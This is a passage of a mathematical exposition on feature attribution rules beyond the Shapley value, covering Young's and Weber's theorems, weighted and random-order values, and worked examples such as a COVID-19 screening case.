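H shows both gaps in the proof. H(0) is the fixed transfer, which the null player condition requires to be 0. The other values of H determine how the features divide their overlap or joint gain. If v({1}) = v({2}), symmetry requires both features to give up the same amount, so H(t) = t/2. Such games exist for every t, so symmetry leaves only the Shapley value.

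If t = 0, the features do not interact, and all rules with H(0) = 0 give the same attributions. This happens at every input if the model is linear and unknown features take fixed replacement values. Each feature then adds the same amount whatever else is known, so the order makes no difference. The choice of rule matters only for models with interactions, or for value functions that create interactions by using correlations in the data.

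The slope restriction is also the only difference here between strong monotonicity and the weaker condition of marginality. With marginality alone, H could be any function. Symmetry fixes H(t) = t/2 under either condition, so Pintér can state Young's theorem with marginality.

### Rules that are not averages over orderings

Fisher proves that any fixed weights on the orderings preserve the properties, then asks whether every rule that satisfies the properties has this form. The answer is no. For two features, a weight of p on the order "1, then 2" and 1 − p on the other order gives H(t) = pt, a straight line through the origin, but H can be curved or have a kink in other rules that satisfy the properties.

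The last row of the table gives an example. The slope of H is ½ for positive t and ¾ for negative t, so the rule satisfies consistency. Its attributions are (1.25, 1.75) in the two-feature game and (0.5, 0.5) in the "either" game, which add up to (1.75, 2.25). Its attributions in the sum of the two games are (2, 2), so the rule is not additive. Marginal contributions are additive, and so is any average of them over orderings with fixed weights. This rule therefore cannot be such an average.

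Fixed transfers also answer Fisher's question, but they are easy to dismiss because they credit features that do nothing. This rule, by contrast, satisfies the null player condition, but it is not additive. Explaining two decision trees separately and adding the results can give different attributions from explaining the sum of the trees.

Game theorists tried to describe all such rules before SHAP existed. In her 1999 paper, Khmelnitskaya replaced symmetry in Young's theorem with other conditions, and wrote that this answered a question Hart raised in 1990. She gave the rule with H(t) = min(t, 0) as an example for two players, and observed that it is neither additive nor an average over orderings. She claimed that with three or more players, the only rules that satisfy efficiency, marginality, monotonicity and the null player condition are averages over orderings with fixed probabilities.

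Khmelnitskaya (2009) withdrew that result ten years later in *Erratum to: "Marginalist and efficient values for TU games"*. The counterexample was a rule in her original paper that she had presented as violating marginality, which it actually satisfies.

The rule credits all players except the last two in a fixed order. It then averages the two possible orders of the last two, with a weight that depends on how they interact. In the notation above, it corresponds to

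H(t) = t · (½ − arctan(t)/π),

where t is now the overlap of the last two players once all the others are present. The slope of this H always lies between 0 and 1. In the two-feature game it gives (1.25, 1.75), the same as the rule with the kink.

The rule satisfies marginality even though t looks like information about two players at once. For each player, t is the difference between what that player adds before the other arrives and what it adds afterwards. Each player's share can therefore depend on t while depending only on that player's own contributions.

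The same construction works with any H whose slope lies between 0 and 1. The features in the fixed order satisfy consistency as before, and the last two satisfy it by the argument for two features. The answer to Fisher's question is therefore no whenever there are two or more features.

According to the erratum, the lemma behind the withdrawn theorem is correct but does not apply to these rules. The lemma assumes that a player's contributions can vary freely from one ordering to another. In a game, many of these contributions must be equal. For example, player 3 adds the same amount whether it joins after 1 then 2 or after 2 then 1. For two features, H completely describes the rules that satisfy efficiency and strong monotonicity. For three or more, these rules include all averages over orderings and many others, and they are much harder to describe.

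### Van Batenburg's corrected theorem

Van Batenburg restores symmetry to the theorem and limits two of the conditions to A, the set of features present in the input.

- Restricted symmetry: if i and j are in A, and fₓ(S ∪ {i}) = fₓ(S ∪ {j}) for every subset S of A that contains neither, then i and j get equal attributions.
- Restricted consistency: if i's marginal contributions to sets of present features are all at least as large in a second model, its attribution there is at least as large.

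He proves that exactly one rule satisfies local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency. If k features are present, it gives each present feature i

φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (k − |S|)! / k!] · [fₓ(S) − fₓ(S \ {i})],

where the sum runs over the subsets S of A that contain i. Absent features get 0.

This formula changes Equation 8 of the SHAP paper by shifting the weights to suit sets that contain i and by counting only the present features. Both changes are necessary. In the earlier example with two present features and one absent one, each present feature adds 1 whether or not the other is known, but Equation 8 gives it only ½. If we shift the weights but still count all three features, the weights become 1/3 for {i} and 1/6 for the pair, and each present feature still gets 1/3 + 1/6 = ½. If we also count only the two present features, both weights are ½. Each present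 feature then gets 1, and the total is 2, as local accuracy requires.

The proof translates models into games and applies Young's theorem. The players are the present features, and the value of a set S is fₓ(S) − fₓ(∅). Van Batenburg shows that local accuracy then corresponds to efficiency, restricted consistency to strong monotonicity, and restricted symmetry to symmetry.

He also has to show that every game comes from some model, because Young's theorem concerns rules for all games. Given a game, he defines a model whose output at hₓ(z′) is the value of the set of features that are on in z′, and whose output everywhere else is 0. This works only if hₓ maps different lists z′ to different inputs, which he assumes. The assumption fails, for example, when we hide part of an image with a black square and that part was already black. The image does not change, and no model can give two different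 outputs for the same image.

Real models are also less varied than the theorem assumes. A classifier's output, for example, may have to be a probability. Pintér shows that Young's theorem still holds for some smaller classes of games, including monotone games, in which adding a player never lowers the value. But he warns that we have to check each class separately. Shapley's own conditions, for instance, uniquely determine the Shapley value for monotone games but not for strictly monotone games, in which every added player raises the value.

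Van Batenburg restricts consistency because he finds it illogical for a condition to depend on features that are supposed not to matter. Uniqueness does not require this restriction, because Property 3 is strong enough as Lundberg and Lee wrote it. To prove this, we can repeat Young's induction with unanimity games on all features, present and absent, and apply steps 3 and 4 only to the present ones. Deleting a term that lacks feature i leaves all of i's contributions unchanged, including those to sets with absent features. Once the baseline and the formula are correct, Theorem 1 lacks only symmetry among present features.

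### What the rules imply for other methods

Lundberg and Lee applied their inference about methods not based on Shapley values to LIME, whose regression weights each set of features. They wrote that Shapley values are the only solution to LIME's fitting problem that satisfies all three properties.

Giving positive weight only to the sets ∅, {1}, {1,2}, …, N shows that this is false. The linear model's n + 1 coefficients can then match the n + 1 values of v on these sets exactly. The solution is φ₀ = v(∅) and φᵢ = v({1, …, i}) − v({1, …, i − 1}), which is the fixed-order rule. A regression of the same form as LIME's can therefore satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency without producing Shapley values.

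The fixed-order rule also takes far less computation. As van Batenburg notes, computing the Shapley values directly takes at least 2ⁿ operations, which is why practitioners use approximations such as Kernel SHAP. The fixed-order rule needs only n + 1 values of v. With 30 features, that is 31 values, compared with more than a billion operations for the Shapley values. An analyst who wanted only the three properties would have no reason to compute Shapley values.

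Young's theorem does support the narrower inference that a method satisfying missingness and symmetry must violate local accuracy or consistency if it does not always give the Shapley values. A LIME regression satisfies symmetry if its weights depend only on how many features are known, it has no penalty term, and it has a single solution. Swapping two features that contribute equally then leaves the fitting problem unchanged, so they get equal attributions. Lundberg and Lee's conclusion is correct for these regressions because the weights supply the symmetry that their theorem omits.

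## Weighted Shapley values: unequal shares from fixed weights

Shapley proposed a rule that gives up symmetry in his doctoral thesis, also from 1953. It is a version of his value in which each player has a positive weight. Haeringer (1998), in *A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value*, quotes Shapley's reason that players may have different "external characteristics", such as bargaining ability. The function v does not record these differences.

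Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, developed the rule further. They start with two players who earn 1 together and nothing alone. The Shapley value gives each of them ½, but an even split may seem wrong if one player has to work harder or represents more people.

To define the rule, give each feature i a positive weight λᵢ, and let the members of T divide the unanimity game on T in proportion to their weights. Additivity then determines the attributions in every other game:

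φᵢ(v) = Σ c(T) · λᵢ/λ(T),

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain i, and λ(T) is the total weight of T. Game theorists call c(T), the coefficient of the unanimity game on T, the dividend of T. Equal weights give the Shapley value.

In the two-feature game with weights 3 and 1, each feature receives all of its own term, and the joint term u₁₂ is divided, with ¾ going to feature 1 and ¼ to feature 2. The attributions are therefore (1.75, 1.25).

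These weights could arise from the way a data scientist stores the features. Suppose feature 1 is a variable spread over three columns, and it affects the output only when all three are known. If we treat the four columns as players, the Shapley value gives each of them ¼ of the joint term. The three columns of feature 1 also share its solo contribution of 1, so together they get 1.75. Treating columns equally can therefore give variables unequal shares of a joint term. Kalai and Samet prove that in any game between groups that can act only when complete, a group's weighted value, with group sizes as weights, is the sum of its members' ordinary Shapley values.

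### Drawing the ordering from the back

The weighted Shapley value is also an average of marginal contributions over orderings, but the orderings are not equally likely. To draw one:

1. Choose the last feature at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
2. Choose the second-to-last feature from the rest in the same way.
3. Continue until every feature has a place.

In the two-feature game, feature 1 comes last with probability ¾, so the average of (2, 1) and (1, 2) is again (1.75, 1.25).

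The two definitions agree on the unanimity game on T. The game's value changes from 0 to 1 when the last member of T becomes known, so that member gets all the credit. The procedure draws features in reverse order, so the last member of T is the first one it draws. All of T is still available at that point, so the member drawn is feature i with probability λᵢ/λ(T), whichever other features remain. This is i's share under the first definition. Both definitions are additive, so they agree on every game.

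Guillermo Owen described the same probabilities in terms of arrival times. Each feature i arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, and has arrived by time t with probability t raised to the power λᵢ. A feature with weight 3 arrives at the latest of three uniformly random times, like a variable that arrives only when the last of its three columns does.

### A larger weight can mean a smaller attribution

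A larger weight makes a feature more likely to come late in the ordering. This raises its share if the features contribute more together than separately, but lowers it if they overlap. The table compares equal weights with weights of 3 and 1. In the sickness example, fever is feature 1 and cough is feature 2.

| Game | Dividend of {1,2} | Equal weights | Weights 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature game | 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.75, 1.25) |
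| "Either" game | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Sickness example | −8 | (1, 1) | (−1, 3) |

Haeringer credits Owen with pointing out in 1968 that the weights measure how slowly players join, not how much power they have. In Haeringer's example with three players, v is 0 for single players, 12 for {1,2}, 6 for each of the other pairs and 12 for all three. Raising player 3's weight from 1 to 3, while the others stay at 1, lowers player 3's share from 2 to 1.8.

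Haeringer wanted weights that do represent bargaining power, so he replaced each weight by its reciprocal whenever a dividend is negative. A strong player then gets more of the gains and bears less of the losses. The change is unsuitable for SHAP because it breaks consistency. With weights 1, 2 and 3 in the game above, player 1 gets about −1.05, although this player never lowers a coalition's value. Consistency requires at least 0, because player 1 would get 0 in a game where everyone contributes nothing, and contributes no less here.

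### Zero weights and tiers

The definition does not work if some weights are zero, because it gives no proportions for dividing a unanimity game among features that all have zero weight. Kalai and Samet solve this with a weight system, which arranges the features in ordered tiers and gives each feature a positive weight within its tier. In a unanimity game on T, only the highest-tier members of T receive anything. A feature thus has zero weight relative to those in higher tiers, but still shares with others in its own tier when T contains no higher-tier feature.

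Suppose feature 3 is in the top tier, and features 1 and 2 are in the tier below with weights 3 and 1. Every ordering with positive probability puts the lower tier first, so feature 3 gets the full value of the unanimity game on {1,2,3}. Features 1 and 2 get ¾ and ¼ of the value of the unanimity game on {1,2}.

If each tier contains a single feature, only one ordering is possible, and we get the fixed-order rule of the previous section. Positive weights can come as close to this rule as we like. In the two-feature game, weights of 1 and 999 give (1.001, 1.999), while the order "1, then 2" gives (1, 2). *A characterization of the family of Weighted priority values* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2022) generalises weighted values to players who are only partially ordered.

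### Why the three SHAP properties hold

Each ordering of the present features gives a fixed-order rule that satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Averaging these rules preserves local accuracy and missingness. It also preserves consistency, because the weights, and therefore the probabilities of the orderings, are the same for both models being compared. If a feature's credit does not fall in any ordering, its average credit cannot fall.

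Consistency is harder to see from the dividends. If feature 1's solo contribution rises by 1 and its contribution when added after feature 2 stays the same, its own dividend rises by 1 but the dividend of {1,2} falls by 1. With weights 3 and 1, its attribution changes by 1 − ¾ = ¼. The change is positive because it equals the probability that feature 1 comes first.

Two features with different weights get different shares of the unanimity game on those two features, which violates symmetry. Each choice of unequal weights is therefore another counterexample to Theorem 1. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) still repeats the theorem's claim. It lists the three properties and, citing Lundberg and Lee, gives the Shapley value as the attribution that satisfies them.

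### Why the weights should not come from the model

An analyst might want to give larger weights to the features that matter most in the model. One way is to use each feature's solo contribution as its weight, as in the proportional Shapley value studied by Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016). The weights then change with the model, so the proof of consistency no longer applies.

We compare the models x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂ + x₁x₂ at the input x₁ = x₂ = 1, setting unknown features to 0.

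| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 3 | 5 |
| Feature 1's contribution if first, if second | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Solo contributions of features 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Attributions with solo contributions as weights | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.25, 3.75) |
| Attributions with fixed weights 3 and 1 | (1.75, 1.25) | (1.75, 3.25) |

Feature 1 contributes the same in both models, so consistency requires its attribution to stay the same. If solo contributions are the weights, its attribution falls from 1.5 to 1.25, because feature 2's larger solo contribution gives feature 2 a larger share of the joint term. Fixed weights keep the shares the same in both models, so feature 1's attribution does not change.

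This rule satisfies symmetry because features that contribute equally have equal solo contributions and therefore get equal weights. It also satisfies local accuracy. By Young's theorem, a rule with both properties that differs from the Shapley value should fail consistency in at least one case.

Weights can depend on the model without breaking consistency. Besner (2019), in *Parallel axiomatizations of weighted and multiweighted Shapley values, random order values*, gives a rule for two players that splits their dividend equally unless it is negative, in which case one player takes ⅓ of it and the other ⅔. Like the rule with the kink in the previous section, it satisfies strong monotonicity, and its split depends only on the sign of the dividend, which either player's own contributions determine. In the failed example, feature 1's weight relative to feature 2 depended on feature 2's solo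 contribution, which feature 1's own contributions do not determine. Fixing the weights in advance is the simple way to guarantee consistency.

The weights can still vary with the input, as the order can in a fixed-order rule. For example, a hospital could give blood pressure one weight when a nurse measured it and another when the patient reported it, but the hospital would have to keep those weights when it replaced the model.

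### Conditions that replace symmetry

Kalai and Samet replace symmetry with a condition they call partnership, which later authors call partnership consistency. The members of a set S are partners if adding a proper subset of S to any coalition of outsiders leaves that coalition's value unchanged. Partnership requires the members of S to divide their combined payoff as they would in a unanimity game on S worth that amount.

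With weights 3, 1 and 1, for example, the weighted Shapley values of the unanimity game on three features are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Features 1 and 2 are partners in this game and get 0.8 together. In a unanimity game on {1,2} worth 0.8, they would split it 3 to 1, which again gives 0.6 and 0.2.

Kalai and Samet prove that the weighted Shapley values, including those with tiers, are the only rules that satisfy efficiency, additivity, the null player condition, positivity and partnership. Positivity means that no player gets a negative amount if adding players never lowers the value. These conditions do not determine the weights. Kalai and Samet suggest basing them on factors such as bargaining ability, patience or past experience.

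They also characterise the Shapley value without listing symmetry. They add a mirror image of partnership, which covers groups where any one member has the same effect as the whole group. Their version of positivity is also stronger: in the games it covers, every player must get a positive amount if none is null. With three or more players, only equal weights satisfy all the conditions. A uniqueness theorem can therefore omit symmetry if its other conditions imply it.

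A version closer to Young's theorem requires the concept of mutually dependent players. Two players are mutually dependent if neither adds anything to a coalition without the other. *Symmetry, mutual dependence, and the weighted Shapley values* (Casajus, 2018) contrasts symmetric players, who are equally productive, with mutually dependent players, who are productive only together. The features in the two-feature game are symmetric but not mutually dependent, because each contributes 1 alone.

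Nowak and Radzik (1995), in *On axiomatizations of the weighted Shapley values*, used mutual dependence in place of symmetry. For a whole family of rules with unspecified weights, the condition reads

φᵢ(v) · φⱼ(w) = φᵢ(w) · φⱼ(v)

whenever i and j are mutually dependent in both v and w. In other words, they must split their joint gains in the same ratio in both games. If the weights are given, Nowak and Radzik use a version of the condition tied to those weights.

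Besner proves that efficiency, strong monotonicity and this condition together characterise the weighted Shapley values with tiers. If we also require a player's payoff to rise strictly whenever one of its contributions rises and none falls, only rules with positive weights in a single tier remain. Adding mutual dependence among present features to SHAP's three properties thus leaves a family of weighted rules and excludes the fixed transfers of the previous section. All features are mutually dependent both in the zero game and in the unanimity game on N, so their attributions would need the same ratios in both. This is impossible if the transfers are nonzero, because the attributions in the zero game are the transfers themselves, which add up to 0, and those in the unanimity game add up to 1.

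*Sign symmetry vs symmetry* (Casajus, 2018) shows that Young's theorem still holds if symmetry is weakened to require only that equal contributors get attributions of the same sign. Any rule with unequal weights must therefore violate even this weaker condition in some game. This happens in the sickness example, where fever gets −1 and cough gets 3.

Casajus allows unequal weights by applying the same-sign requirement only to mutually dependent players. Besner reports that this condition, together with efficiency, additivity and the null player condition, characterises the rules with positive weights. Casajus asked whether strong monotonicity could replace additivity and the null player condition, and Besner's rule with the ⅓ and ⅔ split shows that it cannot.

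Casajus (2020), in *Weakly balanced contributions and the weighted Shapley values*, characterizes the weighted Shapley values without additivity. He combines efficiency and marginality with the condition that if player i gains when j leaves, then j must gain when i leaves, and likewise for losses, though the amounts may differ.

### Weights in recent machine-learning work

The name "weighted Shapley value" can be misleading in machine learning, because *FW-Shapley* (2025) uses it for rules that weight feature sets by size rather than weighting individual features. These rules give equal shares to features that contribute equally, so by Young's theorem, any such rule that is consistent but differs from the Shapley value must violate local accuracy.

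*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts weights on individual features and data points, and combines them with constraints on which must come first. In one experiment, eight providers each supply 100 images for training a classifier. One provider copies images from others, and another copies images and randomly changes their labels.

The ordinary Shapley value gave the copier too much credit. A weighted value with two tiers, original images first and derived ones second, still gave the copier positive credit. Lee and colleagues then used more detailed constraints and gave larger weights to providers they trusted less, including these two. As the weights grew, these providers' images tended to come later in the ordering, after the originals had added most of the value, so their credit fell.

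Lee and colleagues also tested weights on 12 features in census data, using a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They varied one feature's weight at a time from 1/256 to 256 and kept the others at 1. Larger weights lowered the attributions of age, sex and race but raised those of native country, relationship and occupation. The attribution of marital status was fairly stable. These attributions describe the model's performance over the whole dataset, not a single prediction. The researchers use such tests to find attributions that depend heavily on the weights.

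*Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats 20 language models as players, with another model combining their answers into one. With equal weights, the top four models were all paid, and GPT-4 ranked first. The researchers then gave open-source models smaller weights to see how much of the combined performance those models could account for before paid models joined.

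When the paid models' weights were about 2.7 times as large, the open-source model guanaco-33b overtook GPT-4, and the other four paid models dropped out of the top eight. Lee and colleagues argue that the data cannot determine the weights without an external objective. They treat neither ranking as correct and recommend reporting results for a range of weights.

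## Random-order values: any fixed probabilities over orderings

The weights of the previous section produce only some of the possible probabilities over orderings. A random-order value can use any of them. Choose a probability p(π) for each ordering π, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and set

φᵢ(v) = Σ p(π) · [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)],

where the sum runs over all orderings and B is the set of features that come before i in π. The probabilities stay the same for every model. The Shapley value gives each ordering probability 1/n!, and a fixed-order rule gives one ordering probability 1.

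Every random-order value satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, by the same averaging argument as for weighted values. Some other rules also have these three properties, but they all violate additivity. This follows from a theorem that the game theorist Robert Weber wrote up in 1978 and published in 1988.

### Weber's theorem

As Lee and colleagues state the theorem, a rule is a random-order value if and only if it satisfies four conditions:

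- Efficiency.
- Linearity, which is additivity plus the requirement that multiplying v by a constant multiplies the attributions by that constant.
- The null player condition.
- Monotonicity in Weber's sense: if adding features never lowers v, no feature gets a negative attribution.

Khmelnitskaya notes that Weber's monotonicity is the condition other authors call positivity. It is not Young's strong monotonicity.

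Two of the conditions have common variants. Additivity can replace linearity, because additivity and positivity together imply linearity. Weber used a dummy condition in place of the null player condition. As *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) words it, a player i who adds exactly v({i}) to every coalition must receive v({i}). Given efficiency and additivity, the dummy and null player conditions are equivalent.

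Adding additivity to Lundberg and Lee's three properties gives exactly the random-order values, and the Shapley value is only one of them. Suppose that every feature is present and that a rule satisfies local accuracy, consistency and additivity. Adding the zero game to itself changes nothing, so by additivity every attribution in the zero game is 0. The rule therefore has no fixed transfers, and by the earlier argument null features also get 0. If adding features never lowers v, each feature contributes at least as much as in the zero game, so by consistency its attribution is at least 0. The rule therefore meets all of Weber's conditions, so it is a random-order value.

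### The proof as a flow

Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, gives a short proof of the first half of the theorem for voting games. The version below covers games in general.

1. By linearity, φᵢ(v) is a weighted sum of the values v(S), with one coefficient for each set S.
2. Take a nonempty set S without i, and a game worth 1 on S and on S ∪ {i} and 0 on every other set. Feature i is null in this game, so the coefficients of the two sets must cancel. The values therefore pair up into marginal contributions, and φᵢ(v) = Σ pᵢ(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]. (The empty set causes no trouble, because v(∅) = 0.)
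3. Take any set S without i, and a game worth 1 on every set that contains S and at least one more feature, and 0 on the rest. Feature i changes the value only when added to S itself, so it gets pᵢ(S). Adding features never lowers this game, so positivity gives pᵢ(S) ≥ 0.
4. Add up the attributions of all features. By efficiency the total is v(N) − v(∅), so every other v(S) must cancel out of the sum.

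The fourth step is easier to see in a diagram with a point for every set of features. For each feature i outside S, an arrow runs from S to S ∪ {i} and carries the amount pᵢ(S). Efficiency then means that one unit leaves ∅, one unit arrives at N, and at every set in between the amount coming in equals the amount going out. Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018), in *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, express the same requirement with a matrix that has one column for each set. The column for ∅ sums to −1, the column for N sums to 1, and all others sum to 0.

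Every arrow adds a feature, so the flow has no loops and splits into paths from ∅ to N. Each path adds the features one at a time, so it is an ordering. We can assign probabilities to these orderings by starting at ∅ and choosing each next feature with probability proportional to the flow on the arrow that adds it. The chance of using the arrow from S to S ∪ {i} is then pᵢ(S), so the rule is a random-order value.

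Clark and Montgomery-Smith worked out much of their argument before they knew of Weber's. They replace the null player condition and positivity with a requirement that a rule be "reasonable", meaning that if adding features never lowers v, each attribution must lie between the feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions. They show that the rules that are additive, efficient and reasonable are exactly the mixtures of the n! fixed-order rules.

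Without efficiency, the first three steps still work if we use the dummy condition, but each feature may have its own probabilities. Weber reads pᵢ(S) as player i's subjective probability of joining coalition S. The Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power, makes all the coalitions a player could join equally likely. With three players, every arrow carries ¼, so only ¾ of a unit leaves the empty set. For each single-player set, ¼ enters and ½ leaves. In the unanimity game on all three players, each player gets ¼, for a total of ¾.

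Users of the Banzhaf value often rescale it so that the shares add up correctly. Weber objects that the sum combines the beliefs of different people, which he likens to "adding apples and oranges". *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) reports a result from his 1988 work that a rule built from these individual beliefs, expressed as probabilities, is efficient if and only if they all come from one distribution over orderings.

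### Negative weights on orderings

With two features and v(∅) = 0, efficiency, linearity and the null player condition leave a single number p to choose:

φ₁ = v({1}) + p · [v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2})],

φ₂ = v({2}) + (1 − p) · [v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2})].

The attributions add up to v({1,2}) for every real p. If either feature is null, the bracket is 0 and so is that feature's attribution. Rearranging the first line gives

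φ₁ = (1 − p) · v({1}) + p · [v({1,2}) − v({2})],

so p is the weight on the order "2, then 1", and 1 − p is the weight on the order "1, then 2". Both are probabilities only if p lies between 0 and 1. Outside that range one of them is negative, and consistency fails.

If p = 2, the attributions are (3, 0) in the two-feature game, where each feature adds 1 alone and 2 after the other. Suppose the model changes so that feature 1 adds 2 in either position, while v({2}) stays at 1. One of feature 1's contributions has risen and the other is unchanged, but its attribution falls from 3 to 2. In the "either" game, which is worth 1 when at least one feature is known, the rule gives (−1, 2), although neither feature ever lowers the output. Khmelnitskaya uses weights of this kind, some of them negative, to show that her other conditions do not imply monotonicity.

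With four or more features, a negative weight on an ordering can be harmless, because different orderings share arrows. The orderings 1-2-3-4 and 2-1-4-3 together use the same arrows as 1-2-4-3 and 2-1-3-4. Moving equal weight from each ordering in one pair to each in the other therefore changes no attribution in any game.

An ordering of four features is even if it can be reached from 1-2-3-4 by an even number of swaps, and odd otherwise. There are twelve of each. If every even ordering has weight 1/6 and every odd one −1/12, the weights add up to 1 and give the Shapley value. Consistency requires the amounts on the arrows, pᵢ(S), to be nonnegative, but not the weights on the orderings.

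The same overlap affects a claim in *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) that a random-order value equals the Shapley value only if all orderings are equally likely. For rules that apply to every game, this is true with up to three features. With four features, assigning probability 1/12 to each even ordering and 0 to each odd one also gives the Shapley value.

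### Rules that no set of weights can produce

With two features, every random-order value is also a weighted Shapley value. Weights of p and 1 − p give the two orderings those probabilities for any p strictly between 0 and 1, and tiers cover the cases where p is 0 or 1. With three features, the random-order family is larger than the weighted family.

Suppose that a three-word sentence is the input, and that we read it forwards or backwards with probability ½ each. The two orderings are 1-2-3 and 3-2-1. A unanimity game credits whichever of its members comes last:

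| Unanimity game | Last in 1-2-3 | Last in 3-2-1 | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 2 | 1 | (½, ½, 0) |
| {1,3} | 3 | 1 | (½, 0, ½) |
| {2,3} | 3 | 2 | (0, ½, ½) |
| {1,2,3} | 3 | 1 | (½, 0, ½) |

Every pair splits its joint term equally, so a weighted value could match this rule only with equal weights and a single tier, which would give each word ⅓ of the three-way term. This rule gives the middle word nothing, because it never comes last. The rule also violates Kalai and Samet's partnership condition. Words 1 and 2 are partners in the three-way game, so they should split their combined ½ equally, as they would in a game of their own, but word 1 gets all of it.

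Random-order values have n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2ⁿ + 1 free parameters, compared with n − 1 for a choice of positive weights, where only the proportions matter. The first count starts from the n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ arrows, since each of the n features can join any of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets without it. The flow along these arrows must satisfy one equation at each of the 2ⁿ sets, and one of these equations follows from the others, so we subtract 2ⁿ − 1.

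| Features | Positive weights | Random-order values | Probabilities of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 17 | 23 |
| 10 | 9 | 4,097 | 3,628,799 |

The last column is n! − 1. With four or more features, it is larger than the third column because many different probabilities over orderings then give the same rule.

We can check the count with unanimity games. A linear rule is determined by how it divides the total of 1 in each unanimity game, and dividing 1 among the members of the game's set T takes |T| − 1 numbers. For three features, that is one number for each of the three pairs and two for the full set, which gives 5 again.

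Il Idrissi and colleagues also describe a larger set, the Harsanyi set, which consists of the attributions we get by dividing each dividend in any non-negative proportions. For example, it includes the attribution that splits each pair's dividend equally but gives feature 2 all of the three-way dividend. No ordering probabilities produce this, because a feature that comes last of three also comes last in each of its pairs, so its share of the three-way dividend cannot exceed its share of either pair's dividend.

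The rule breaks consistency because it puts a weight of −½ on feature 2's contribution to {1}. If that contribution rises by 1 and feature 2's other contributions stay the same, feature 2's attribution falls by ½. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) cites the general result that the random-order values correspond to the Harsanyi proportions that meet certain further restrictions. These are the restrictions that keep every pᵢ(S) nonnegative.

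### The screening example in full

*The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* gives all the numbers we need to work through Fisher's made-up screening case. The analyst's estimate that the health-care worker has COVID-19 depends on which facts are known:

| Known facts | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| No cough | 0.05 |
| Fever | 0.20 |
| Positive swab | 0.96 |
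| No cough, fever | 0.15 |
| No cough, positive swab | 0.93 |
| Fever, positive swab | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.98 |

The three facts have 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88 to share, and the six orderings divide it as follows:

| Ordering | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, fever, swab | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Fever, cough, swab | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Cough, swab, fever | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
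| Fever, swab, cough | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Swab, cough, fever | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Swab, fever, cough | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| Equal weights (Shapley value) | −0.033 | 0.072 | 0.842 |

The first two rows are identical because cough and fever do not interact until the swab result is known. Until then, fever adds 0.10 with or without the cough result. If the swab always comes last, the attributions are −0.05, 0.10 and 0.83, no matter how we divide the probability between the two orderings.

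Fisher suggests giving less weight to orderings that start with the swab, because clinics rarely take one before checking for fever and cough. Suppose that the swab comes first with probability q and last otherwise, and that cough and fever are equally likely to come in either order. Fever then gets 0.10 − 0.06q. If one worker in ten has the swab first, that is 0.094, about 30 per cent more than its Shapley value of 0.072. (Whether the order of measurement should set the probabilities at all is a separate question.)

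Some conclusions do not depend on the probabilities. In every row, the missing cough lowers the estimate, fever raises it, and the swab gets at least 0.79 of the 0.88, so the same is true of any average of the rows. An analyst who only wants to know which fact mattered most does not have to choose between orderings here, but one who wants to compare fever with the missing cough does. Fever's attribution has the opposite sign to the missing cough's and is twice its size if the swab comes last, but ten times its size in the order "fever, swab, cough".

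### The Weber set

For a given game, the Weber set contains all the attributions that random-order values can produce. It consists of the n! lists of credits, one for each ordering, and every weighted average of them.

The range of a single feature within this set is easy to find. Any set S without i can come just before i in some ordering, so the range runs from i's smallest marginal contribution to its largest. In the screening example the ranges are:

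- No cough: −0.05 to −0.01.
- Fever: 0.03 to 0.10.
- Positive swab: 0.79 to 0.88.

The ranges alone don't determine which attributions are possible. For example, no probabilities produce the attributions −0.04, 0.04 and 0.88, although these lie within the ranges and add up to 0.88. The swab gets 0.88 only in the order "cough, swab, fever", and in that order the other two get −0.05 and 0.05.

The attributions have a fixed total, so we can draw the Weber set for three features in a plane. For this game it is a four-sided figure. The first two orderings share a corner, and "swab, cough, fever" lies inside the figure, so mixtures of other orderings can reproduce its credits. Both results are specific to this game. As rules for all games, the six fixed orders are all different, and none is a mixture of the others.

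In the sickness example, the two orderings give (5, −3) and (−3, 5), so each symptom's attribution can range from −3 to 5, and even its sign depends on the probabilities. An analyst who can choose the probabilities after the fact can report fever as the cause of the whole score or as something that reduced it, and defend either answer as a random-order value. Consistency does not prevent this, because it assumes the same probabilities for both models.

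The ranges also show when a feature the model ignores can receive credit. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider a model that outputs X₁ + X₂, where the two features are independent and have the same variance. A third feature, X₃, is not in the formula but has correlation ρ with X₁. They divide the variance of the output over the whole population among the features, and define the value of a set as the share of that variance its features can predict.

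Feature X₃ contributes ρ²/2 if it becomes known before X₁ and nothing if it becomes known after. Its value can therefore range from 0 to ρ²/2, and the Shapley value is the midpoint, ρ²/4. If X₁ came before X₃ in every ordering, X₃ would get 0. But in a second model with output X₃ + X₂, which ignores X₁, the same orderings would give X₁ the full ρ²/2. No fixed probabilities over orderings give the ignored feature 0 in both models.

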